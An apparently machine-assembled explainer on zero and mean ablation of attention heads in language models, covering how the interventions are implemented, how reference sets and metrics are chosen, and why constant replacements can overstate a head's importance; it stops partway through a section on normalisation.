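# Zero and mean ablation of attention heads: how they are done, why they can overstate a head's importance, and what to use instead

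## Attention heads and the idea of removing one

Ablation means disabling one part of a trained neural network and measuring how much worse the network performs without it. In language models, the part is often an attention head, a unit that copies information from earlier tokens in a text to the current one. Researchers disable a head by overwriting its output, usually with zeros or with the head's average output. If the model then does worse at some task, they conclude that the head contributed to that task. This conclusion can be wrong because the rest of the model still receives the replacement value, which can itself hurt performance.

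### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the architecture behind almost all large language models, each token becomes a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. A typical layer contains an attention block, which is the only part that moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The attention block has a dozen or more heads that run in parallel.

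Both blocks compute an update and add it to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the vector at each position is a running sum, called the *residual stream*. An earlier head's output reaches a later layer only as one term in this sum, which a normalisation step usually rescales first.

After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix and gets one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

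$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of token $y$. It follows that the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If the logit of "colder" exceeds that of "warmer" by 2, the model gives "colder" about 7.4 times the probability.

### What one head computes

A head does two things at each token position: it settles which earlier positions to take information from, and what to copy from them. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ (after normalisation). The head multiplies $x_j$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$, each much shorter than $x_j$ itself. At position $t$ it compares its query with the key of every permitted position and passes the results through a softmax:

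$$\alpha_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le t}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $\alpha_{t,j}$ are positive and sum to one, and together they make up the head's attention pattern. The head then averages the values with these weights and maps the result back to the width of the residual stream:

$$o_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

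$W_O$ is the head's slice of the layer's *output projection*, the matrix that mixes the outputs of all the heads before they join the residual stream. The attention block's update is the sum of $o_t$ over its heads, so it makes sense to talk about removing a single head.

Induction heads show both jobs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes them as heads that complete repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, then at the next A the head attends to that B and raises its logit. This usually improves the prediction but sometimes makes it worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley", and a model that has just acquired induction heads gets worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

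The attention pattern and the copied content come from separate matrices, so a head can attend strongly to a token without adding anything that helps produce the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example in which the model has to infer the answer, "Yuki", from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. One head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but adds a vector that doesn't raise the logit of "Yuki". Another puts a weight of only 0.08 there but adds a vector that does. Ranking the two heads by attention weight would wrongly favor the first.

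### Why attention weights are not enough

Attention patterns are easy to plot, and for some years people treated the plots as explanations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a survey by Kadem and Zheng (2026), describes this history. Researchers found heads that linked verbs to their objects or pronouns to the people they referred to, which suggested that the model relied on those links. But in 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention distributions could produce the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often changed little.

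Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, found many heads with readable patterns in a transformer that summarises news articles. One head concentrated on locations, and some gave named entities about three times the attention that their share of the text would predict. The researchers then switched off the heads one at a time. Only removing one head, which was specially trained to copy words from the article, changed the ROUGE-1 score (word overlap with a reference summary) by a statistically significant amount.

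This shows that a tidy attention pattern is weak evidence of a causal role. The pattern shows where the head took its information from in one run of the model. The only way to find out whether the output depended on that information is to change what the head does and run the model again. The location head may still have contributed to the output, since ROUGE-1 is a coarse measure and another head may have done the same work.

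### Replacing a head's output

Most of the literature uses one of three replacements. *Zero ablation* replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. *Mean ablation* replaces it with the head's average output over a reference set of inputs. *Resample ablation* replaces it with the head's output on another input drawn at random.

The *ablation effect* is the intact model's performance minus the ablated model's performance. It is positive when ablation makes the model worse and negative when ablation improves it. Its value depends on the performance measure, and two measures are the most common.

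One is loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. Lower loss is better, so the subtraction turns round:

$$\Delta_{\text{loss}} = L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}$$

When the loss is computed with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) studied a small model with four layers of four heads each. Partway through training, zeroing the most influential head raised the loss by 1.41 nats in one version of the task, which means the probability of the right token (its geometric mean) fell to about a quarter of its previous value.

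The other is logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

$$\Delta_{\text{logit}} = (z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}})_{\text{intact}} - (z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}})_{\text{ablated}}$$

Logit difference suits tasks with two candidate answers. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compare models with people on items such as "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets…", where the options are "colder" and "warmer". Logit difference depends only on the logits of those two tokens. If an ablation lowers both equally and raises the logit of an irrelevant third token, the loss rises but the logit difference doesn't change, so the ablation can look harmful when measured by loss alone.

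Papers also differ in what they mean by "mean-ablate". *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses it for making a head attend equally to all permitted tokens. Gema and colleagues use it for replacing the head's query with a fixed average query. In both cases the head still copies values from the current input, so neither is mean ablation in the sense above, and the effects are not comparable.

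### Where the method came from

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the pattern for much of what followed. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $\xi_h$ that is either 1 or 0,

$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(x) = \sum_h \xi_h\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x),$$

and set one gate at a time to 0, which is zero ablation. They did this to an English-to-French translation model and to BERT, a model for classifying and filling in text, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

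Removing a single head usually made little difference. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder had a statistically significant effect when removed, and in four of those eight cases the translations improved. The most harmful removal lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, by only about half a point from 36.05. Most layers also worked with only one head. One exception was the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder, where keeping only the best head lowered BLEU by more than 13 points.

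Heads that are dispensable one at a time cannot all be removed together. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from across the whole model, starting with those that a gradient-based score ranked lowest, they could take out about 20% in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance fell noticeably. After that it fell sharply. The result therefore doesn't show that most heads do nothing, and their phrase "redundant given the rest of the model" correctly limits the claim to removing a head while the others stay in place.

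Olsson and colleagues used ablation to test whether induction heads account for in-context learning, which they measured by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They zeroed each head's contribution to the residual stream in many training snapshots of small models with one to six layers, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations. In the version they mainly report, they also held later heads' attention patterns fixed. They likened the procedure to a genetic "knockout" experiment, in which a biologist disables a gene to learn what it does. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

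In that study, removing most of the *other* heads seemed to increase in-context learning, which was measured by how much better the model predicts late tokens than early ones. That gap can widen in a damaged model, because a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. The study also did not draw the same strong conclusion for models with MLPs, because ablating a head might shift the inputs of an MLP layer and "break" its neurons even if the head had no meaningful role there. That possibility makes the comparison with a gene knockout less reassuring.

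Both replacements are still in common use. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, calls zeroing a head and measuring the change a standard way to find which components are responsible for a behaviour. Studdiford and Lupyan zeroed heads in gemma-4-12b, a current open model, to find out what makes its answers resemble people's. Compared with zeroing randomly chosen heads, zeroing the heads most sensitive to a problem's incidental content (a painting or a mountain) lowered the agreement with human accuracy more, and zeroing those most sensitive to the abstract relation (north or south) lowered it less. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses mean ablation, replacing between 1% and 20% of heads with mean values just before the output projection and tracking the rise in loss at each position over 10,000 documents.

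### What a drop in performance can mean

A head is *necessary* for a task if the model fails without it, and *sufficient* if the head is enough to do the task. As Kadem and Zheng point out, ablating one head tests necessity rather than sufficiency. Even then, it can miss heads that matter. If two heads each deliver the same fact to the same place, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both makes the model fail at the task. Both heads would therefore look unimportant when tested one at a time.

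If removing a head severely damages every kind of output, that is little evidence that the head has a specific role in translation or arithmetic. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) therefore uses a selectivity score, which is the damage to the target family of tasks minus the largest damage to any other family.

To test whether a head is sufficient for a task, researchers keep it and ablate the alternatives. Michel and colleagues ran a partial version of this test when they removed all but one head in a single layer and left the other layers intact. The full version keeps only a *circuit*, a subset of components claimed to carry out the task, and replaces everything else. This feeds the model many substitute values at once, and any harm they cause counts against the circuit.

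*Over-penalisation* refers to this harm, the part of an ablation effect that comes from the replacement value and not from the loss of the head's information. Suppose a head outputs the same vector $b$ whatever the text. It carries no information about the input, but the later layers learned their weights with $b$ always present in the sum. If a researcher sets the output to zero, those layers receive a residual stream unlike any in training, or *off-distribution*. Performance may well fall, and all of that fall is over-penalisation. Mean ablation would put $b$ back, so the measured effect would be exactly zero. Real heads' outputs vary with the input, so mean ablation does not avoid the problem as completely for them. *Marginals Before Conditionals* gives over-penalisation as a caveat to its own zero ablations, including the 1.41 nats above, and names mean replacement as one of the more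 faithful alternatives it leaves to future work.

Researchers usually want to measure the other part, the loss of what the head contributed to the model's *semantic expressivity*, which is its capacity to represent differences of meaning in its input and carry them into its output. In the soup example, a model that answers "warmer" when the soup is on the stove and "colder" when it is on the table has represented such a difference and acted on it. If one head alone carries the soup's location to the end of the sentence, overwriting that head with a constant erases the difference, and the model has to give the same answer to both versions. If the location instead arrives intact by another route, a later MLP may still malfunction because of the unusual vector it receives, and the model's score could drop just as much.

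## Carrying out a zero or mean ablation

To ablate an attention head, the researcher scores the intact model on a set of test prompts, runs it on the same prompts again while overwriting the head's output, and subtracts the second score from the first. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output, a difference of one line of code. The result also depends on which prompts the researcher tests, which token positions they overwrite, how many heads they remove at once and, for mean ablation, which inputs they average over.

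### The procedure

In pseudocode:

```
intact = score(model, test_prompts)

for each layer l and head h:                      # mean ablation only
    mean[l,h] = average of z[l,h] over the reference set

for each layer l and head h:
    run the model on test_prompts, and at the input
    to layer l's output projection overwrite
        z[l,h] with 0                             # zero ablation
        or with mean[l,h]                         # mean ablation
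    ablated = score of this run
    restore the head
    effect[l,h] = intact - ablated
```

Here `z` is the head's weighted average of value vectors, before the output projection maps it to the width of the residual stream. In the earlier notation, $z_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j} v_j$ and $o_t = W_O z_t$.

### Choosing prompts and a measure

The test prompts should require the behavior being studied and little else. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The prompts were made by filling 15 templates with random names, each a single token so that the whole answer is one prediction.

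Their main measure was the logit difference between the two names. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. But the model gave that name an average probability of only 49%, so much of the rest must have gone to words other than the two names. The logit difference leaves out those other words, which is convenient for studying how the model chooses between the names.

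A broader measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the intact model's whole output distribution $p$ with the ablated model's distribution $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between the original and ablated models' output distributions is zero only when the two agree on every token. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, chose it because it works for any task with a one-token answer. Its drawback is that it also counts changes unrelated to the task, but it can expose a broken model that still scores well. One of their tasks asks for a plausible end date after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two digits above 32 count as correct. Some heavily cut-down models reached 100% accuracy.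 They think this is probably because a model that always answers "99" is always right. Such a model would have a large KL divergence from the original.

Which heads appear to matter can also depend on the measure. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated two kinds of heads in 12 models: induction heads, and "function vector" heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task illustrated by a prompt's examples. When they scored the models on answering a new question after ten worked examples, removing function vector heads did the most damage. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. They then switched to the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, which was also called in-context learning: the fall in loss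 between the 50th and the 500th token. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as the models grew. Whether to score answers by accuracy or by log-probability is a separate choice, and it matters most when the model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong.

### Capturing and replacing the output

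Researchers usually intervene with a *hook*, a function that runs when the model reaches a named point in its computation and can read or overwrite the value there. *The Hook System*, a manual page for the interpretability library TransformerLens, gives an example that zeroes one head in layer 5. The function sets the head's slice of the activation `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` to zero and returns the result.

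That activation is `z` in the pseudocode, where each head's vector still occupies its own slice. The output projection mixes contributions from all the heads in the layer into every number, so zeroing a slice after it doesn't remove any particular head. Huang found this error in existing code.

Averaging can happen on either side of the projection, because $W_O$ is linear:

$$\mathbb{E}[W_O z] = W_O\, \mathbb{E}[z]$$

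Averaging `z` therefore gives the same ablation as averaging the head's contribution to the residual stream. García-Carrasco and colleagues use this linearity to shrink the model by permanently deleting heads. Zero ablation is equivalent to deleting the head's query, key, value and output matrices, and mean ablation is equivalent to also adding a fixed vector to the layer's output.

On the second run, everything upstream of the head stays the same, as do the head's own queries, keys and attention weights. The model recomputes everything downstream from the altered residual stream, including the attention patterns of later heads, unless the researcher holds those patterns fixed.

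The user must remove the hook before ablating the next head. TransformerLens does this automatically when the hook is attached for a single run, but a hook added by hand stays until the user clears it. If the first head's hook is still attached when the second head is ablated, the second score measures the effect of ablating both. Before the experiment, Huang runs tests to check that the hook zeroes the requested slice and nothing else, and that removing it restores the original output exactly.

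The loop runs one evaluation per head, or 144 for GPT-2 small. This takes little compute for a small model. Huang's full pipeline, which also covers a control task, took about 200 seconds on one Apple M5 processor without a graphics card.

### What to average over

Zero ablation needs no reference set, so it is easy to run and reproduce. In mean ablation, the reference set largely determines what the experiment tests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that replacing a head's output with its mean deletes the information that varies across the reference set and preserves the information that is constant across it.

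An average over general text, such as thousands of web pages, preserves very little. This suits a study of loss on general text, where the test inputs and the reference inputs come from the same source. On a narrow task, it may remove more than the researcher wants. For example, in the sentence about Mary and John, some head might signal that the next word is a name. In general text the next word is usually not a name, so the average largely lacks this signal. The measured effect then includes the loss of information that a name comes next, as well as information about which name it is.

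Averaging over the task's own prompts has the opposite fault. The average keeps the prompt format and everything else the prompts share. Wang and colleagues rejected this option because one name occurs twice in all their test sentences. The average output of a head that detects this repetition would still signal it, so replacing the head's output with that average would leave part of the solution in place.

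Even the answer can survive in the average if the answers are unbalanced. To take an invented case, suppose that a head writes a vector $u$ when the right answer to the soup question is "colder" and $-u$ when it is "warmer". If a fraction $p$ of the reference prompts have the answer "colder", the average is

$$\mu = p\,u + (1-p)(-u) = (2p-1)\,u$$

With $p = 0.5$ this is the zero vector, and the ablation removes the head's information completely. With $p = 0.9$ it is $0.8u$, so the head now pushes towards "colder" on every prompt, with 80% of its former strength. If the test prompts have the same nine-to-one mix, the average push towards the right answer is $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ of what it was. If the logits respond in proportion, the ablation's measured effect is only 36% of the head's contribution.

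Mean ablation can make a function vector head look unimportant if the mean is taken over prompts that all illustrate the same task. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt average each head's output over prompts that illustrate one task. They then take prompts in which they have shuffled the example answers, so that the examples no longer illustrate the task, and replace the head's output with the average. A head scores high if this raises the model's score for the right answer. For such a head, the average over one task's prompts is all or a good part of its contribution, so mean ablation with that average leaves much of the contribution in place. Including many different tasks in the reference set avoids the problem, because the task then varies.

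Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that used their original templates but had three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". This average keeps the grammar and the fact that a name should follow, but loses the identity of the names and the fact that one of them is repeated. The ablation effect therefore measures roughly the loss of those two pieces of information.

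This is probably the best choice for a sharply defined task, but it requires the researcher to decide beforehand which words are crucial, and the head's measured effect depends on that decision. Miller and colleagues similarly argue that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. They compared seven earlier studies on six choices, including the replacement value, the token positions and the set of components ablated, and found that no two studies made all six choices the same way.

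### One average or one per position

A head's output has a value at every token position, so the average can be a single vector for all positions or a separate vector for each. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write the second kind as

$$\mu_{h,t} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}}\left[a_{h,t}(x')\right]$$

where $a_{h,t}(x')$ is what head $h$ adds to the residual stream at position $t$ on reference input $x'$. The single average also runs over $t$.

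Using a separate average for each position preserves information about position, which some heads supply and later layers may need. The first token is an extreme case because a head there can attend only to that token, so its output may be quite different from its output elsewhere. A single average over all positions would replace that output with a value typical of the middle of a text.

Per-position means work well only if corresponding words fall at the same position in every prompt. If position 7 holds a verb in one prompt and a name in another, the average at position 7 blends two unrelated outputs. García-Carrasco and colleagues therefore recommend building prompts from one template and filling it with single-token words. Wang and colleagues, who had 15 templates, computed a separate mean for each.

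Finer averages use less data each. For $n$ independently drawn prompts, the expected squared distance between the estimated average and the true one is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu - \mu\|^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the head's output at that position. With $n = 1$ the "average" is the output on one random prompt, and mean ablation turns into resample ablation. With a thousand prompts the leftover noise is a thousandth of the head's own variance. Splitting those thousand evenly over 15 templates leaves about 67 for each average, which is usually still plenty. Miller and colleagues list the size of the reference set as a further choice that a study has to make.

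### The last token or all tokens

Ablating heads only at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, misses heads that contribute to the answer from earlier positions. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues propose, "name mover" heads act at the last token and copy the right name to the output. They depend on other heads that act at the second "John" and detect that this name has occurred before. Ablating those other heads only at the last token would leave their output at the second "John" unchanged.

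Overwriting a head at every position catches both kinds, but it also removes whatever else the head does in the sentence. If the researcher already has a claim about where a head acts, overwriting it only at those positions tests the claim more fairly. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as pairs of a head and a token position. The circuit includes 26 heads but only 1.1% of all such pairs in the model.

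For a first scan without such a claim, ablating heads at all positions is safer because it can reveal a head that matters at any one of them.

### One head or many

Ablating heads one at a time ranks them, but it is wrong to add up their effects. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows why, using four first-layer heads of a small model.

The intact model answers 84.3% of the probe questions correctly. Zeroing each of the four heads alone lowers accuracy to 83.1%, 80.7%, 77.2% and 59.6%, so most of them would look dispensable in a scan of single heads. Zeroing all four together lowers accuracy to 15.1%, a drop of 69.2 percentage points, which is nearly twice the sum of the four separate drops (36.6 points). Zeroing four other heads from the same layer leaves accuracy at 84.7%.

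The effects of ablating parts of a group separately can also add up to more than the effect of ablating the whole group. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablates five induction heads, then the rest of a larger group that contains them, then the whole group. In four models, the effects of the two parts add up to well over the effect of the whole. This can happen when the two parts work in sequence, since ablating either one is enough to disrupt the sequence. Olsson and colleagues found more generally that in-context learning depended in a complicated way on which heads they ablated, and was not a sum of single contributions.

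GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and $2^{144}$ subsets, too many to test every combination. Researchers therefore choose groups of heads by some other score and ablate each group at once. Yin and Steinhardt removed the top 1% to 20% of heads by induction or function vector score. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) zeroes the 2% of heads in each layer that behave most like induction heads. Both studies compare the result with removing the same number of random heads, because removing many heads usually does some harm regardless of which ones are removed.

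García-Carrasco and colleagues remove heads cumulatively instead. They start at the last layer and test each head in turn. If removing a head raises the KL divergence from the original model by less than a threshold, they leave it out while testing the next one. This yields a small working model, but each head's measured effect depends on which heads have already been removed, so testing them in a different order could leave a different set.

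### One forward pass or a whole generated answer

Most of the experiments above need only one forward pass per prompt. The text is fixed, the model predicts one token, and any change in the score comes from the ablation. If the model writes a long answer, the ablation acts at every step, and each token it changes becomes part of the input for later steps, so one early change can alter the rest of the answer.

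Park and colleagues studied which heads help models solve competition mathematics, where an answer can run to thousands of tokens. They chose zero ablation because they could not build a good reference set for mean ablation. Prompts and answers varied in length, content and stage of reasoning, so a given position had no consistent content to average over. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mean-ablating either of two groups of five heads lowered the score on one benchmark from about 60 to about 50, so the pilot barely distinguished the groups.

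The difficulty with the reference set is real. The pilot is a weaker argument, since the two groups may matter about equally. Preferring zero ablation for its larger contrast assumes that the contrast reflects what the heads do rather than how removing each group disrupts the later layers.

Their zero-ablation results are also hard to interpret. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing the heads they had linked to reasoning lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem exam, from 30.0 to 26.6, a difference of about one problem. Zeroing heads linked to trivia questions lowered the score on all four benchmarks to 0, which suggests a general breakdown more than the loss of one skill. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the AIME score from 40.0 to 53.3. Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are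 removed completely, not as a faithful estimate of what the heads compute.

### Why researchers often prefer the mean

The usual argument for mean ablation starts by splitting a head's output into a constant and a part that depends on the input:

$$a_{h,t}(x) = \mu_{h,t} + \delta_{h,t}(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta$, the variation around the reference average. $\delta$ is the part of interest when studying what information about *this* text the head passes to later layers.

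The constant can matter a great deal even though it carries no such information, as in the earlier example of a head that outputs the same vector for every text. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a bias term. They found zero ablation noisy and thought this might be the reason.

Some models have constants of this kind written into their weights. GPT-2 adds a fixed vector $b_V$ to each of a head's values. The attention weights sum to one, so the vector passes through the weighted average unchanged:

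$$\sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\,(W_V x_j + b_V) = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\, W_V x_j + b_V$$

The head therefore adds $W_O b_V$ at every position. Zeroing the head removes this vector, and mean ablation keeps it. Researchers sometimes first move such constants from the heads into the layer's bias, as Bhargav and Gu did in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024). This leaves the intact model's outputs unchanged, but zeroing a head no longer removes this constant. Zero ablation can therefore have different effects on two versions of a model that produce the same outputs, while mean ablation has the same effect on both.

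Researchers use mean ablation to look for heads that mostly add a constant. Bhargav and Gu, for example, trained a transformer with three layers of eight heads on sequences of vectors in which each vector is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a fixed vector, $\vec a_n = c\,\vec a_{n-1} + \vec d$. The model had to infer $c$ and $\vec d$ from the sequence. The heads in the middle layer, which they call the first because they count from zero, seemed to contribute almost nothing directly to the output. When they replaced these heads' outputs with their means over 1,000 samples, the mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They concluded that these heads' outputs depend little on the input and that the heads are less useful than others.

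The error doubled, though with only one significant digit the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 5. It stayed tiny in absolute terms. The largest vector in each sequence has 40 components and a length between 1 and 2, so its average squared component is between 0.025 and 0.1, at least a hundred times the error after ablation. The model clearly still did its task, so the input-dependent part of these heads' output matters little to the predictions. The constant part may still matter because mean ablation left it in place, so "less useful" safely describes only the input-dependent part. Zeroing the same heads would test whether the later layer relies on the constant part.

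### One head, two drops

In an example with invented numbers, a model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John with an average logit difference of 3.0 between the right name and the wrong one. A researcher zeroes one head's output, and the difference falls to 1.2. She then restores the head and replaces its output with its average over a reference set, and the difference is 2.4.

| Run | Logit difference | Ablation effect | Drop |
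|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | – | – |
| Zero ablation | 1.2 | 1.8 | 60% |
| Mean ablation | 2.4 | 0.6 | 20% |

The percentage is the effect divided by the intact score. It has a natural meaning here because a logit difference of 0 means that the model gives both names the same probability. The odds of the right name over the wrong one are about 20 to 1 in the intact model, about 3 to 1 in the zero-ablated model and about 11 to 1 in the mean-ablated model.

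Both drops are correct measurements. Since both replacements lowered the score, a reader can conclude that the model does worse on these sentences without the head's usual output, and that most of the 60% drop does not come from losing information that distinguishes one sentence from another. Each replacement is the same for every sentence, so both runs remove that information equally, yet their scores differ by 1.2. That difference comes entirely from which constant the later layers receive.

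The 1.2 may not all be over-penalisation. If the researcher averaged over the task's own sentences, the average may still contain the information that one name is repeated, which the model loses only when the head outputs zeros. The 0.6 isn't the head's true contribution either, because it leaves out anything useful that remains in the average and includes any harm the average itself does. If one paper reports a 60% drop from zeroing a head and another reports a 20% drop from mean-ablating a different head, the two figures are no reason to think the first head matters more.

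## Why the measured drop can exceed what the head contributed

In the last example, the two drops differed only because the later layers received different constants. One constant can cause a larger drop than another for several reasons, some of which also apply to mean ablation.

### What every constant removes

A head's output on text $x$ can be written as $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average output and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from that average. Only $\delta(x)$ can carry information about which text the model is reading, and replacing the output with any constant, such as zero or $\mu$, removes all of that information.

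Take the soup example again, with one head alone carrying the soup's location. With any constant in its place, the model gives "warmer" the same probability $p$ after both sentences. If the two sentences are equally common and the model divides all its probability between "warmer" and "colder", its average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

This is smallest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals $\log 2$, or about 0.693 nats. If the intact model gave the right answer a probability of 90%, its loss was about 0.105 nats, so the ablation must raise the loss by at least about 0.588 nats. That increase reflects a real reduction in the meanings the model can express.

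The increase can also be larger. Suppose the constant resembles the head's usual output for soup on the stove, and the ablated model gives "warmer" a probability of 95% after both sentences. The loss is then 1.52 nats, which is 0.83 more than at $p = 0.5$. The model has lost the same information either way, so the extra 0.83 nats come from the choice of constant.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of damage *deletion* and *spoofing*. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by information that the replacement value inserts. This inserted information can make the model treat one text like another, as in the soup example, or in a way that it never treated any training text. Every replacement chosen independently of the input deletes all of the head's information about the input, so they attribute any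 difference in damage between such replacements to spoofing.

They estimated the size of this difference by searching for the constant that does the least harm. Using GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, they measured how far each ablation moved the model from its original predictions. For the median component (a head or an MLP), the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean. By this measure, most of the damage from zero and mean ablation came from spoofing. The true share could be higher, since even the best constant may insert some information. The comparison measures the total excess but doesn't show how much each possible mechanism contributed.

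### A constant that later layers expect

In the simplest mechanism, zero ablation removes the head's average output, which later layers have learned to compensate for. In toy case A, a head outputs $10 + s$, where $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. The later part of the model subtracts 10, and the target is $s$. The intact model is always right, so its squared loss is 0.

If a researcher replaces the head's output with a constant $c$, the model outputs $c - 10$ on every input. Because $s$ averages 0 and $s^2$ is always 1, the expected loss is

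$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c - 10 - s)^2\right] = (c-10)^2 + 1$$

The 1 is the cost of no longer knowing $s$, and no constant can avoid it. The other term is over-penalisation:

- Zero ablation sets $c = 0$, and the loss is $100 + 1 = 101$.
- Mean ablation sets $c = 10$, and the loss is 1. The formula has its minimum there, so the mean is also the best constant.
- Resample ablation outputs $10 + s'$, where $s'$ comes from another input. The model then outputs $s'$, which equals $s$ half the time (loss 0) and differs from it by 2 half the time (loss 4). The average loss is 2.

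Resampling does worse than mean ablation because it pushes the model towards a definite answer that is wrong half the time, while mean ablation leaves the model at a neutral 0. The head would look about a hundred times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation.

Real heads may have much smaller averages. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, looked at the individual numbers, or "neurons", that make up the heads' outputs before the output projection. Most were distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, and a minority were centred elsewhere. If every neuron in a head averages zero, zero and mean ablation are the same intervention.

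In at least one case, removing the heads' average output seems to have added little to the measured drop. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tried both zero and mean ablation on the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zeroing them lowered performance by 40.6 points, and mean-ablating them lowered it by 36.3. The gap of 4.3 points is smaller than either standard deviation over four random samples of problems (6.8 for zero ablation and 5.9 for mean ablation).

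García-Carrasco and colleagues removed components from GPT-2 small one after another, with a fixed threshold for the allowed rise in KL divergence. At the same threshold, zero ablation generally left a larger model than mean ablation because more of the removals exceeded it. They attribute this to zeros being more likely to push later components off-distribution. That is plausible, but their evidence is the performance gap itself. An average over the task's prompts can also preserve part of the solution, which would produce a gap in the same direction.

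The clearest evidence comes from vision transformers, some of which process a few extra tokens, called registers, alongside the tokens that represent patches of the image. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports that zeroing the registers lowered classification accuracy by up to 36.6 percentage points. Replacing them with their mean, with noise or with the registers from another image kept performance within about 1 point of the intact model. Registers from another image carry no information about the current one, so losing that information can account for very little of the 36.6-point drop.

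Parodi and colleagues also used cosine similarity to measure how much each intervention changed the direction of the patch vectors inside the models. All the replacements changed the vectors, but zeroing changed them disproportionately. This supports the explanation that zeros disrupt later processing. The result may not fully apply to heads, though, because a register is a whole token and a head's output is only one term in a sum.

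### A change in length that affects every component

Removing one head can change the strength of every other component's contribution, because most models rescale the residual stream before each block. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector $r$ by its length $\|r\|$ and multiplies it by the square root of its number of entries $d$ (and then by learned weights):

$$\hat{r} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

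Suppose a head adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to the sum of everything else, which has length 4. By Pythagoras, the total has length 5. If a researcher zeroes the head, the total has length 4, so the model divides by 4 instead of 5, and every other component's contribution reaches the next block 25% larger. If the head's output had instead partly cancelled the rest, removing it would have lengthened the total and made all the other contributions smaller.

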